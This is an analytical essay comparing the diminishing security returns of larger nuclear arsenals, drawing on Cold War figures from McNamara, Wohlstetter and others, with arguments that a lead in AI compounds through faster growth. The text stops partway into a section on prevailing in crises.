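# Saturating returns to nuclear weapons and compounding returns to AI

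## What does it mean for returns to saturate or to compound?

Writers on security who compare nuclear weapons with artificial intelligence (AI) often claim that returns to nuclear weapons saturate and returns to AI compound. Returns saturate when each added unit brings less benefit than the one before, until more brings almost none. On this view, a state able to hit back after an attack is about as safe with a few hundred warheads as with several thousand, so being behind in numbers matters little. Returns compound when what a state already has speeds the growth of what it will have next. The argument for AI is that whoever gets ahead tends to get further ahead, because AI can speed up research on AI and the income it earns can buy more of it.

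Together, the claims imply that rivals could tolerate very unequal arsenals but perhaps not very unequal AI. That conclusion doesn't obviously follow, because "saturating" and "compounding" describe different things.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Critics of such work object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Hatz thinks the comparison is still worth making, partly because nuclear strategy has precise terms for describing how rivals behave, which are useful even where AI turns out to work differently.

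### Deterrence and the size of an arsenal

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable harm in return. Defence, by contrast, would stop the attack itself, for example by shooting the bombers down. A deterred attacker could still do the damage but chooses not to, so the opponent's beliefs matter as much as the weapons. According to a writer for the U.S. Naval Institute (1964), the enemy has to understand that retaliation is possible and then decide that the risks and losses from a step exceed the gains.

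A threat to retaliate does little to deter an attacker who can destroy the retaliating force first. In 1941 the United States stationed B-17 bombers in the Philippines, hoping to deter Japan. The bombers were lined up for take-off, which, according to Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), made them an attractive target and enticed Japan to strike first. A state therefore needs second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack.

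The classic statement is by Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) disputed the journalist Richard Rovere's claim that aggression would be folly for the Soviet Union even if it had ten thousand missiles with warheads and America had only ten obsolete bombers, each with one hydrogen bomb. Wohlstetter assumed that the bombers were at ten separate points, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater, and still estimated the chance of any one of them surviving at about one in a million. The Soviet Union could fire a thousand missiles at each shelter, so if the missiles succeed or fail independently, each needs only about a 1.4% chance of destroying its shelter to produce that result. Survival was only one of six hurdles on Wohlstetter's list. The force must be affordable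 and safe to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated.

Minimal deterrence (also called minimum or finite deterrence) is the policy of holding no more nuclear weapons than retaliation requires. In the 1950s the US Navy argued that a few missiles on submarines, which are hard to find, would deter as well as a much larger number on land. They would also give leaders more time in a crisis, since nobody would have to fire them quickly for fear of losing them. China long followed a policy of this kind, and India calls its version "minimum credible deterrence". The number of weapons needed depends on how much damage the opponent finds unacceptable, which outsiders can only estimate, and on how many weapons a first strike would destroy. It rises if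 the opponent invests in counterforce (targeting weapons and command systems instead of cities). China has been modernising its force partly because its leaders worry about American sensors, precision weapons and missile defences.

### General-purpose AI and what it means to lead in it

This comparison concerns general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A chatbot that also writes software and analyses images is one example. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses nearly the same definition and excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The breadth matters because a general-purpose system can add to a state's income, weapons and research at the same time, whereas a warhead has one use.

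That makes a lead in AI harder to measure than a warhead count. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models a state or bloc that leads in AI and one that follows, with separate gaps in the quality of their AI, how widely they have deployed it, and the hardware available to run it. A country might have the best model and hardly use it. A writer for the Modern War Institute at West Point, drawing on the work of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, notes that broadly useful technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread, and that a state's ability to adopt them often mattered more than inventing them. The writer adds that a lead in AI is hard to see from outside. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, but no such filter will detect a rival's best AI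 system.

Even for quality alone, there are two ways to state the gap. The time lag is the number of months the follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. The capability ratio is the leader's capability divided by the follower's at one moment. Most published measurements are closer to a time lag. Epoch AI, a research group that scores models on a combined index of many tests, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reported in late November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

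Index scores do not convert easily into ratios. In the first months of 2026, the best models with openly downloadable weights trailed the best closed ones by four months, or 8 points on the index, according to Epoch AI. The leading models scored a little under 160, but that does not make the open models five per cent less capable. A ratio requires a quantity with a unit, such as income or the amount of research done in a year. The same lag can also produce very different ratios, depending on how fast the quantity grows. A follower seven months behind has about two thirds of what the leader has if the quantity doubles every year, but only one 128th if it doubles every month.

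### The value curve and the growth curve

Discussions of returns often conflate two curves. The value curve describes how much security or power each added unit brings. The growth curve describes how fast the stock grows and whether it contributes to its own growth. The claim that returns to nuclear weapons saturate is about the value curve, while the claim that returns to AI compound is mostly about the growth curve.

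As an invented example of the value curve, suppose that every 50 warheads that reach an opponent destroy half of its remaining industry. Then 50 warheads destroy 50% of it, 100 destroy 75%, 200 destroy about 94% and 400 destroy more than 99%. Doubling the number from 200 to 400 adds about six percentage points. If losing half its industry would already deter the opponent, the warheads beyond the first 50 are nearly wasted. Robert McNamara, US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, used real estimates of this shape to argue about how many warheads were enough.

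But those numbers count only warheads that arrive. Suppose the opponent can destroy 95% of the force before launch. A state that owns 400 warheads then delivers 20 and destroys about a quarter of the opponent's industry, while a state that owns 4,000 delivers 200 and destroys 94%. The size of the arsenal matters a great deal under those conditions, which is a version of Wohlstetter's objection to Rovere. The value curve still flattens eventually, since 8,000 warheads would deliver 400 and destroy only about six percentage points more than 4,000 would. But when few warheads survive, it flattens at a much larger arsenal. Here a state has to own 4,000 warheads to do the damage that 200 would do if all of them arrived.

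On growth, the clearest treatment is Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). In ordinary exponential growth an economy adds the same percentage each year, and two economies growing at the same percentage keep the same ratio. If American output is eight times British output today, it stays eight times. Superexponential growth is different, because the growth rate itself rises as the economy gets bigger. Forethought's reason for expecting it is that, after artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do) and robots able to do the physical work, output could buy more labour, which would make more output. The formula is

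Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting size, t is time and k sets the speed. At any moment the growth rate is k times the current size, so the bigger economy grows faster. Take k = 0.05 per year, a leader that starts at 2 and a follower that starts at 1:

| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Year in which the follower reaches the leader's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
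| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 15 |
| 8 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 18 |
| 9 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 | 19 |

The ratio goes from 2 to 11 in nine years. The time lag never moves: the follower is ten years behind throughout. Somebody who tracked only the lag would report that nothing had changed. (In year 10 the formula gives the leader infinite output, so it can only describe a stretch of growth before some limit bites.)

This model is deliberately simple. It leaves out trade between the countries and diffusion, the spread of a technology to others by trade, publication, copying or theft. Forethought regards diffusion as the most serious objection to its argument, and concedes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. The model does show that compounding alone does not widen a lead. If two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. The lead widens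 only if being ahead makes the leader grow faster than the follower.

### Four combinations

Since the two curves are separate, they can combine in four ways.

| | The stock does not feed its own growth | The stock feeds its own growth |
|---|---|---|
| **Added units bring less and less** | Nuclear weapons as minimal deterrence describes them | AI that races ahead while its value to security levels off |
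| **Added units keep bringing more** | Nuclear weapons that could disarm a rival | AI that gives its leader growing power over others |

The usual contrast, between the top left corner and the bottom right, is sound for the growth curve. A warhead in a silo costs money to guard and maintain, and contributes nothing to the reactors and factories that would make the next one. Aza Raskin, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said in an interview for Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, "Nukes don't make better nukes, but AI does make better AI". AI can also feed its own growth more slowly, as in Sytsma's model, where income from deployment pays for more hardware and experience with deployment improves the technology.

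The bottom right corner needs more than that, however. A commentator for the Australian think tank Lowy Institute describes nuclear rivalry as a stalemate and the race to AGI as a winner-takes-all sprint. For the winner to take all, the leader's AI has to grow quickly, and that growth has to keep adding to the leader's power over rivals. Fast growth does not establish that the second condition holds. At the extreme, the leader would have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to permit complete world domination.

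It might fail if the leader's AI doubles every few months while the follower keeps submarines that the leader cannot find. Sam Winter-Levy, interviewed with Nikita Lalwani by 80,000 Hours, argued that a contest between states with nuclear weapons depends less on who has more weapons or the stronger economy than on a "balance of nerves", meaning who will run the higher risk of escalation. If he is right, a huge lead in AI might make the leader rich without letting it dictate to the follower. This case is the top right corner. Lalwani acknowledged that very rapid AI progress could change the answer.

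In the bottom left corner, nuclear weapons keep gaining value if enough of them, accurate enough, could destroy a rival's whole force before it fires. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that for decades no nuclear power could do this to another without suffering devastating retaliation, and that a large AI lead could change that. A lead in AI might therefore move nuclear weapons from the top row to the bottom.

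### Relative and absolute position

A state's absolute position is its own income, weapons and ability to protect its people. Its relative position is how it compares with other states. The two can move in opposite directions. Forethought gives the example of an American government deciding whether to let its companies sell AI services abroad. Blocking the sales would lower American output but raise America's share of future world output by slowing the spread of the technology. A government that cared only about absolute position would let the companies sell. The follower could also become richer every year while its share of the world economy shrank towards zero.

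Shrinking that far would not by itself mean losing independence. Sytsma distinguishes the capacity for dominance, which comes from unequal resources, from the political intent to use it. But a follower still has reason to worry about capacity, because intentions can change faster than economies.

For relative position to matter more in AI than it did with nuclear weapons, being ahead would have to speed the leader's growth by more than diffusion helps the follower. The extra capability would also have to keep bringing security or power. If some level of AI is enough to protect a state, a follower that reaches it a year late loses little, however far ahead the leader is. The leader would also have to be able to use its advantage before the follower caught up, even though the follower could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Finally, the contrast depends on returns to nuclear weapons having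 saturated. If larger arsenals gave their owners real advantages in a crisis, or a real prospect of disarming an enemy, then relative position mattered in the nuclear age too, and it would have to matter even more in AI for the contrast to hold.

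## How many nuclear weapons are enough to deter an attack?

The idea that a modest nuclear arsenal protects a state about as well as a huge one is nearly as old as the bomb. Bernard Brodie, an American strategist, set it out in *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), when only the United States had atomic bombs and no rocket could yet carry one across an ocean. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb, had called it a weapon for aggressors. Brodie thought this was true only if the aggressor had no retaliation to fear. An aggressor who feared retaliation, he argued, would know that even the winner would suffer far more destruction than Germany had in losing the Second World War, and that no victory would justify it.

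Brodie added that a good chance of retaliation, or just the attacker's belief in one, would be enough to deter an attack. He concluded that it would make "relatively little difference if one power had more bombs" than its opponent, because the side with more would still lose its cities.

Brodie thought deterrence required the victim to be able to hit back after an attack, and he did not expect that ability to arise by itself. He wanted the retaliatory force spread over many large reservations, with its bombs underground, its own communications, and a commander free to act if the government was gone. He also expected one or two powers to get far ahead in the aircraft and rockets that carry bombs. He thought such a lead could be enormous, at least up to a level beyond which further development might matter little.

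In *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained why older wars were a poor guide to the value of a larger nuclear stockpile. A larger army used to let a state protect its own people while it conquered another's. A larger nuclear stockpile does neither, because the side with fewer weapons can destroy the other's cities without first defeating its forces. Kenneth Waltz, also a political scientist, focused on how leaders make mistakes. Before nuclear weapons, a leader could easily come to expect a quick win with few losses. That mistake is much harder to make about a country that can destroy several of one's cities, and nobody needs an exact count of its warheads to see the danger. *Minimum Deterrence and its Critics* (Forsyth, Saltzman and Schaub, 2010) cites Waltz and goes further, assuming that leaders are not sensitive to the number of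 weapons a rival has.

### The Pentagon's calculation

Turning this argument into a number requires deciding what the opponent values and how much of it must be at risk. McNamara's Pentagon chose people and factories. Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who worked in its Systems Analysis Office, published the results in *How Much Is Enough?* in 1971. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the period, McNamara used the same figures in his posture statements, the annual reports explaining the defence budget to Congress.

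The calculation assumes that the Soviet Union has already attacked and that the United States then delivers a given number of warheads, each equivalent to one megaton (a million tons of TNT). One hundred warheads would kill about 37 million people, 15% of the Soviet population, and destroy 59% of Soviet industry. Two hundred would kill 21% and destroy 72%. McNamara's posture statement of January 1968 extended the calculation to 400 and 800 warheads in a table that NRDC, an American environmental group, later reprinted in its study of the US war plan. The last two columns below show the extra damage per additional warhead at each step.

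| Warheads delivered | People killed | Share of population | Share of industry | Deaths per added warhead | Industry destroyed per 100 added warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% | 370,000 | 59 points |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% | 150,000 | 13 points |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% | 110,000 | 2 points |
| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% | 55,000 | 0.25 points |

The industry column saturates almost completely, with the step from 400 warheads to 800 adding one percentage point. Deaths level off much more slowly, and each of those extra 400 warheads still kills 55,000 people on average. So the claim that returns saturate is very strong if the loss of industry deters an attack, but considerably weaker if the loss of people does.

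The curves flatten because attackers strike the biggest targets first. A few large cities hold much of a country's industry, and once those are destroyed, further warheads fall on smaller places. Leitenberg (2026) points out that because cities can't move, the list of targets is more or less constant, so the result depends on the attacker's weapons and on how many of them the enemy has already destroyed.

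How sharply the industry curve bends depends partly on what counts as industry. McNamara's draft memorandum to President Johnson, *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), lowered the previous year's estimates of industrial damage at every level of attack because its new index counted only gross industrial product. The older index had also given weight to war industries, which were concentrated in a few places, so a few weapons had seemed to destroy a large share of the total.

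### Why a quarter of the people and half of the industry

McNamara's criterion for "assured destruction" was the ability to kill 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and destroy 50% of Soviet industry. On the figures above, 100 delivered warheads would destroy enough industry but not kill enough people. Interpolating between the rows of the table gives about 180 warheads to kill 20% of the population and about 290 to kill 25%.

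The 20% figure does not come from the calculation. Enthoven and Smith called it a judgment that McNamara had reached and that the President, Congress and apparently the public had accepted. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear policy, McNamara first asked for the ability to destroy 25 to 30% of the population and two thirds of industry. That would take roughly 290 to 400 warheads, so relaxing the criterion cut the requirement by about 100.

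It had a bureaucratic use too. The Air Force wanted anywhere from 2,400 to 10,000 Minuteman missiles. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser at the time, later wrote that McNamara settled on 1,000 because Congress would find that acceptably large, and not because he could show that strategy required it. William Kaufmann, an adviser to McNamara, described assured destruction as mainly "a device to try to fend off the Air Force", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*. The criterion gave a defence secretary a reason to stop buying, and it could do that only because the curve flattens. (The "mutual" in mutual assured destruction came from a critic, Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, who wanted the acronym.)

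The best-known public version is a speech in San Francisco, published as McNamara (1967), *Mutual Deterrence*. He said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging over a megaton each, and that 400 of them delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry. The posture statement four months later gave 30% and 76%, which suggests the estimates were rough, but both sets of figures comfortably meet the criterion.

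McNamara explained that the United States needed 2,200 weapons on alert, even if 400 were enough, because the capability had to survive a surprise attack on American missiles, bombers and command systems, and planners had to assume the worst plausible case. By his numbers, the alert force could lose four fifths of its weapons and still deliver 400.

### Other estimates of "enough"

Officials before and after McNamara also named figures. Brookings' *How Much Was Enough* collects several from 1957 to 1995, and the table adds the figure from Forsyth and colleagues. The figures differ partly because they are counts of different things.

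| Who | Year | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admiral Arleigh Burke, US Navy | 1957 | 232 | Warheads needed to destroy the Soviet Union |
| General Maxwell Taylor | 1960 | "A few hundred", read by Brookings as 300 | Missiles sufficient to deter |
| McNamara | 1964 | 400 | Equivalent megatons, roughly one-megaton warheads, needed to deter |
| Harold Brown, former defence secretary | 1990 | 1,000 | Warheads in the arsenal |
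| Forsyth and colleagues | 2010 | 311 | Warheads in the arsenal |

Some official proposals were much larger. A report for the US Strategic Command, co-written by the former Air Force secretary Thomas Reed, called for about 5,000 strategic weapons. The National Security Council proposed 2,500 in 1995, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the proposal.

Burke asked for many more warheads than the 232 he thought would destroy the Soviet Union, so that enough would survive a Soviet attack. Fifteen Polaris submarines, with 16 single-warhead missiles each, could have carried 232 warheads. He asked for 45 submarines, with 29 always deployed. Those 29 would carry 464 warheads, twice his estimate, and the whole fleet would carry 720.

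Forsyth and colleagues, all three at Air Force schools or headquarters, got the figure of 311 from an actual force of 100 land-based missiles, 192 missiles on eight submarines, and 19 bombers. They argue that if a surprise attack destroyed half of it, more than 150 weapons would remain, and that no state could withstand them.

By McNamara's standard, though, it might not be enough. The weapon that Forsyth and colleagues use to illustrate the damage has a yield of 300 kilotons. Because blast damage grows more slowly than yield, it counts as about 0.45 equivalent megatons. If all 150 surviving weapons were that size, they would total fewer than 70 equivalent megatons, which is below the first row of the Pentagon's table. This doesn't trouble Forsyth and colleagues, whose own standard is far lower. They quote Bundy's remark that ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history". They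 consider a small arsenal sufficient mainly because of what they believe about the people to be deterred, and less because of any calculation of damage.

### Why survival matters more than size

The damage figures, like those in the invented example earlier, count only warheads that arrive. Their number is

delivered = arsenal × share surviving × share reliable

where "reliable" covers everything that can go wrong between the order to fire and the target. Consider two invented states. One owns 1,000 warheads in silos that its enemy can find, and an attack leaves a tenth of them. The other owns 300 on submarines, of which two thirds are at sea and out of reach. In both, 80% of the surviving warheads work and get through. The first state delivers 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 80 warheads. The second delivers 300 × 0.67 × 0.8 = 160, or twice as many from less than a third of the stock.

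Turned around, the formula gives the arsenal a state has to own in order to deliver 200 warheads, again with 80% reliability:

| Share surviving | Arsenal needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 278 |
| 50% | 500 |
| 10% | 2,500 |
| 1% | 25,000 |

Doubling either the size of an arsenal or the share that survives an attack doubles the number of warheads that arrive. Survival matters more in practice because the surviving share can range from almost none to almost all, and because the enemy can affect it. Suppose each enemy warhead has a 70% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. One warhead per silo leaves 30% of the silos, two leave 9%, and three leave under 3%. The state with 1,000 warheads in silos then delivers 240, 72 or 22, depending on how many warheads its rival can aim at each silo. The state with submarines delivers 160 in every case, as long as its rival can't find the submarines.

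A rival's larger arsenal makes little difference to a state whose weapons would survive any attack. It matters a great deal when a state's weapons are at known locations, which is the vulnerability Wohlstetter warned about.

*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, on the budget for fiscal year 1968, compared the ten-year cost of a thousand pounds of missile payload in land-based Minuteman missiles and in submarine-launched Polaris missiles.

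| | On alert and reliable | After a light Soviet attack | After a heavy Soviet attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman II | $6.2 million | $6.9 million | $62.0 million |
| Polaris A-3 | $31.8 million | $31.8 million | $31.8 million |

Before an attack, a pound of Polaris payload costs five times as much as a pound of Minuteman payload. A heavy attack raises the cost of each surviving pound of Minuteman payload tenfold, while the cost of Polaris stays the same, so Polaris becomes cheaper. Government censors removed the losses from the two attacks from the published text, but the costs imply that the light attack destroys about 10% of the land-based force and the heavy attack about 90%.

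The 90% was a hedge against a threat that McNamara thought unlikely. In his 1965 memorandum, he estimated that if the Soviet Union fired all its available missiles at American forces around 1970, more than half of those forces would survive. Whether submarines will stay hidden is still an open question, and AI is one of the things that could affect it. *Minimum Deterrence* (2013), a critique by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, sets out to challenge assumptions it attributes to advocates of small arsenals, including that submarines will remain invulnerable for 30 to 50 years.

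### Can anyone know what will deter?

Keith Payne, the study director of that critique, is a former Pentagon official and a persistent opponent of the saturation argument. Payne (2012) objected that the Cold War method answered a very hard question with "apparent mathematical precision". Payne (2016), in *Why US Nuclear Force Numbers Matter*, argues that nobody knows the smallest force that will deter, and that the answer would change with the opponent, the time and the circumstances. He quotes a scholar who admitted in 1961 that no one knew whether the Soviet Union would be deterred by the prospect of losing ten cities or fifty, and guessed that the threshold was nearer ten.

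The National Institute for Public Policy argues that leaders often don't see their situation, or decide, in the uniform way that small-arsenal proposals assume, and that some have knowingly risked the destruction of their societies for a goal they cared about more. Even a leader who weighs the costs sensibly may have bad alternatives. RAND's 1959 critique *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* pointed out that in some circumstances Soviet leaders might feel that waiting would risk many more than ten million Russian dead. The threat of ten million dead would not deter them then, because deterrence depends on how an attack compares with the alternative.

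McNamara had already conceded in a 1965 memorandum that the United States "cannot and need not state with precision" how much destruction would deter an attack. He could accept this uncertainty because more warheads would have added little destruction. Suppose Soviet leaders would have accepted the loss of 72% of their industry. The next 600 warheads would have raised the loss to 77%, and it is hard to imagine a government that would accept the first loss but be deterred by the second.

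The same reply works less well for the population threshold. If it was really 35% of the population instead of 20%, the number of warheads that must be delivered rises from about 180 to about 620. If half the force survives a first strike and 80% of the surviving warheads work, delivering 620 requires owning about 1,550. Uncertainty about the opponent and losses in a first strike can therefore justify an arsenal several times larger than 311 within McNamara's framework, but not one of 10,000.

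Forsyth and colleagues, by contrast, doubt that leaders compare percentages at all. They say that in theory the smallest number of weapons that deters is two, one that the enemy might destroy and one that it knows it can't. Any adviser who proposed a first strike would then have to say which of the country's own cities it should give up in exchange. They also note how much American officials worry when a country like North Korea gets even a handful of weapons, which would be odd if only large numbers mattered.

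Forsyth and colleagues' historical evidence is weaker. They cite the 1999 Kargil war, when India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir a year after both had tested nuclear weapons and kept the fighting limited. But both arsenals were small, so the case can't show that a small arsenal deters a large one, and they themselves call it a close call. China is a better example because it built up its conventional forces and influence for decades with far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia. But nobody can say how many of those warheads were needed to deter an attack, or whether anyone would have attacked China if it had none.

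Payne concedes that his side speculates too, but argues that a varied and flexible force is the more prudent guess when everyone is guessing and a mistake would be catastrophic. That is a reasonable way to choose, but it doesn't determine how many weapons are enough, as McNamara's criterion was meant to do.

The flatness of the curve doesn't refute his stronger argument, which is that the Pentagon's table measures damage to cities, while the opponent may care more about something else. Harold Brown, then defence secretary, said in 1980 that American forces should be able to threaten "what the Soviets consider most important to them", which could include their armed forces and the party's system of control. Those targets were numerous and often protected, so damage to them would level off at a much larger number of warheads, if the attacker could destroy them at all.

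Payne also doubts that a force fit only for destroying cities could protect America's more than 30 allies, because an enemy might not believe that a president would invite the destruction of American cities to protect a foreign one. Forsyth and colleagues reply that losing the ability to promise allies this protection might not be bad, since alliances can drag states into larger wars. That may be right, but it largely concedes that 311 warheads are enough only for a narrower purpose than American governments have wanted their nuclear weapons to serve.

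## What can a larger nuclear arsenal buy that a small one cannot?

Extra warheads soon add little to the damage a state can do to an enemy's cities, but a state might also want to hit airfields and missile sites. In September 1961, Robert McNamara recommended a much smaller nuclear force to President Kennedy than the Air Force and Navy wanted. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* compares the two forces for each kind of target, so its figures are a harder test of the saturation claim than the city-damage curve.

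By 1967 McNamara's force would have had 4,180 weapons on alert. The services' force would have had 5,890 and cost about $10 billion more over five years. McNamara's calculation assumed that the United States would strike back after a well-planned Soviet attack with little warning. The table shows the share of each kind of target that each force would be expected to destroy, under middling and pessimistic assumptions. "Soft" missile sites have little protection against blast, while "hard" ones have a lot.

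| Soviet target, 1967 | Median, McNamara's force | Median, services' force | Pessimistic, McNamara's force | Pessimistic, services' force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban-industrial floor space | 79% | 79% | 68% | 68% |
| Bomber bases | 94% | 99% | 81% | 99% |
| Support airfields | 72% | 96% | 7% | 78% |
| Soft sites for intermediate-range missiles | 85% | 92% | 2% | 96% |
| Soft sites for intercontinental missiles | 82% | 97% | 43% | 97% |
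| Hard sites for intercontinental missiles | 7% | 25% | 1% | 5% |

The extra 1,710 weapons destroy no additional floor space. McNamara assigned surviving weapons to cities and bomber bases first, and both the larger and smaller forces had enough to cover the cities.

McNamara concluded that the services' proposals had "strongly diminishing returns" and would destroy very little more. That is right for cities, but his figures don't support it for most other types of target. In the pessimistic case, which he considered improbable, the larger force destroys 96% of the soft intermediate-range sites, which threatened America's allies, and the smaller one destroys 2%. He expected the Soviet Union to have between 400 and 1,100 hard sites by 1967, with one missile at each. Even under middling assumptions, the larger force would leave three quarters of them, or at least 300 missiles.

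The larger force would also have lost a smaller share of its weapons. On middling assumptions, McNamara's force would deliver 1,508 weapons, or 36% of those on alert, while the services' force would deliver 3,826, or 65%. Most of the difference in size came from Minuteman missiles in dispersed silos, so the larger force probably fared better because a Soviet attack would have had far more silos to hit. If an enemy has a limited number of warheads, adding weapons can increase the share that survives.

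McNamara rejected minimal deterrence for two reasons. First, if deterrence failed or a war started by accident, the ability to hit Soviet forces could limit the damage and help end the war on acceptable terms. Second, minimal deterrence would make an American nuclear response to an attack on allies less likely, which would weaken deterrence of such attacks.

He also rejected a force big enough to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike. He thought it almost certainly infeasible, since the United States had no prospect of destroying missile submarines at sea in a sudden attack, and the Soviet Union could defeat the attempt cheaply. Such a force might also provoke an arms race and would take money from conventional forces abroad.

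Relative numbers still mattered to McNamara, although he thought the United States could have three times as many missiles as the Soviet Union and be inadequately protected if they were unhardened and close together. He argued that even if US forces were well protected, a large Soviet lead could overwhelm that protection, worsen the outcome of a war and make Soviet leaders more aggressive in the meantime. He wrote that he had "no intention of letting ourselves be seriously out-numbered". His reasons cover the main benefits that people still claim for a larger arsenal, which are limiting damage, protecting allies and prevailing in crises.

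### Limiting the damage

A state can limit damage by destroying enemy weapons before they are launched, but the benefit depends on how many survive. By the Pentagon's later estimates, if a country like the Soviet Union of the 1960s faced 800 one-megaton warheads, destroying half of them before launch would save 22 million people but only one percentage point of industry. Destroying seven eighths would save 59 million people, but the remaining 100 warheads would still kill 37 million and destroy 59% of industry.

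Destroying only part of an enemy's arsenal saves an enormous number of lives without making the war tolerable. The last 100 warheads destroyed would have done more damage to industry than the 700 destroyed before them, so the benefit per warhead destroyed rises steeply as a state gets close to disarming its enemy. Returns to a larger arsenal can therefore rise again for a state that might disarm its opponent, even though they flatten for a state seeking only to retaliate.

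Whether that is possible depends heavily on accuracy. The standard approximation for one warhead aimed at one silo is

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

where P is the chance of destroying the silo, R is the distance within which the explosion would destroy it, and C is the "circular error probable", the distance from the target within which half of all warheads land. For an invented silo that an explosion within 150 metres would destroy:

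| Circular error probable | Chance that one warhead destroys the silo | Warheads needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 300 metres | 16% | 14 |
| 150 metres | 50% | 4 |
| 75 metres | 94% | 1 |

An attacker would need 4,200 of the least accurate warheads for 300 silos, but only 300 of the most accurate. Higher yield is a poor substitute for accuracy, because the radius within which a warhead destroys a silo grows roughly with the cube root of its yield. Doubling that radius takes about eight times the yield, and improves the chance of destroying the silo only as much as halving the warhead's typical miss distance.

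A lead in counterforce lasts only as long as the other side can't or doesn't respond, because the targets can change too. Leitenberg, writing in 1985, gave the example of a missile that could destroy a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch of pressure but would probably fail against one built for 2,000. The United States had a great advantage for many years, but it lost much of its counterforce capability from the mid-1970s as the Soviet Union hardened its silos and put several warheads on each missile, even though American forces hadn't got worse.

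By then Americans were worrying about the reverse problem. Paul Nitze, a former senior Pentagon official, argued that the Soviet Union could destroy most American land-based missiles with a small part of its own force. He thought an American president would then hesitate to retaliate, because the remaining Soviet warheads could destroy American cities, and that Soviet leaders could extract concessions because both sides expected this. Brodie, Bundy and others replied that the attack wouldn't succeed and that Soviet leaders could never count on an American president doing nothing. In 1983 the Reagan administration in effect accepted that the missiles would remain vulnerable.

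Brodie and Bundy had the stronger argument, because American submarines could have inflicted the damage in the Pentagon's table even without any land-based missiles.

Since the Cold War, the debate has centered on accuracy and sensors. The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The End of MAD?* (2006) that the United States was close to being able to disarm Russia in a first strike. In later work they argued that better accuracy was making hardened silos vulnerable and that better sensors were making mobile weapons harder to hide. They also dispute that Cold War governments thought superiority was pointless. Carnegie Endowment (2023) quotes their judgment that both superpowers saw the benefits of primacy and "neither was willing to risk falling behind".

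Small arsenals are the most exposed to such changes. The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang modelled first strikes on China in *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) and concluded that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured. On this view, China relied on its enemies' doubt that they could find every missile.

Numbers matter at that scale. If an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each mobile launcher, independently of the others, it has a 36% chance of destroying all of a force of 20 but only a 0.6% chance of destroying all of a force of 100. Assuming independence favors the larger force, though, because a breakthrough in tracking could expose every launcher at once, and building more of the same kind would then help much less.

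### Protecting allies

An American promise to use nuclear weapons for an ally would be easier to believe if the United States could first destroy most of the Soviet weapons that threatened its own cities. This connects McNamara's two objections to minimal deterrence, and it means the case for protecting allies with a large arsenal depends partly on how well counterforce works.

The Soviet Union didn't attack Western Europe after the American counterforce advantage faded in the 1970s. That may mean the advantage wasn't needed, or that Soviet leaders never meant to attack. The United States also had troops in Europe, and it still keeps nuclear bombs there. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that 100 to 120 of them are at six or seven airbases in allied countries.

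France has only about 290 warheads, less than a tenth as many as America, but its government evidently thinks they can help to protect other countries. In July 2025 France and Britain declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that in March 2026 President Macron said France was discussing nuclear cooperation with Germany and announced that he had ordered an increase in the number of French warheads. He may have ordered the increase for reasons other than protecting other countries.

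### Prevailing in crises

A state might also use its weapons for compellence. Unlike deterrence, this means trying to make an opponent do something, such as withdraw troops or give up territory. In *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, Ruiz and Preble (2026) argue that advocates of superiority confuse the two and expect that weapons suited to preventing an attack will also extract political concessions.

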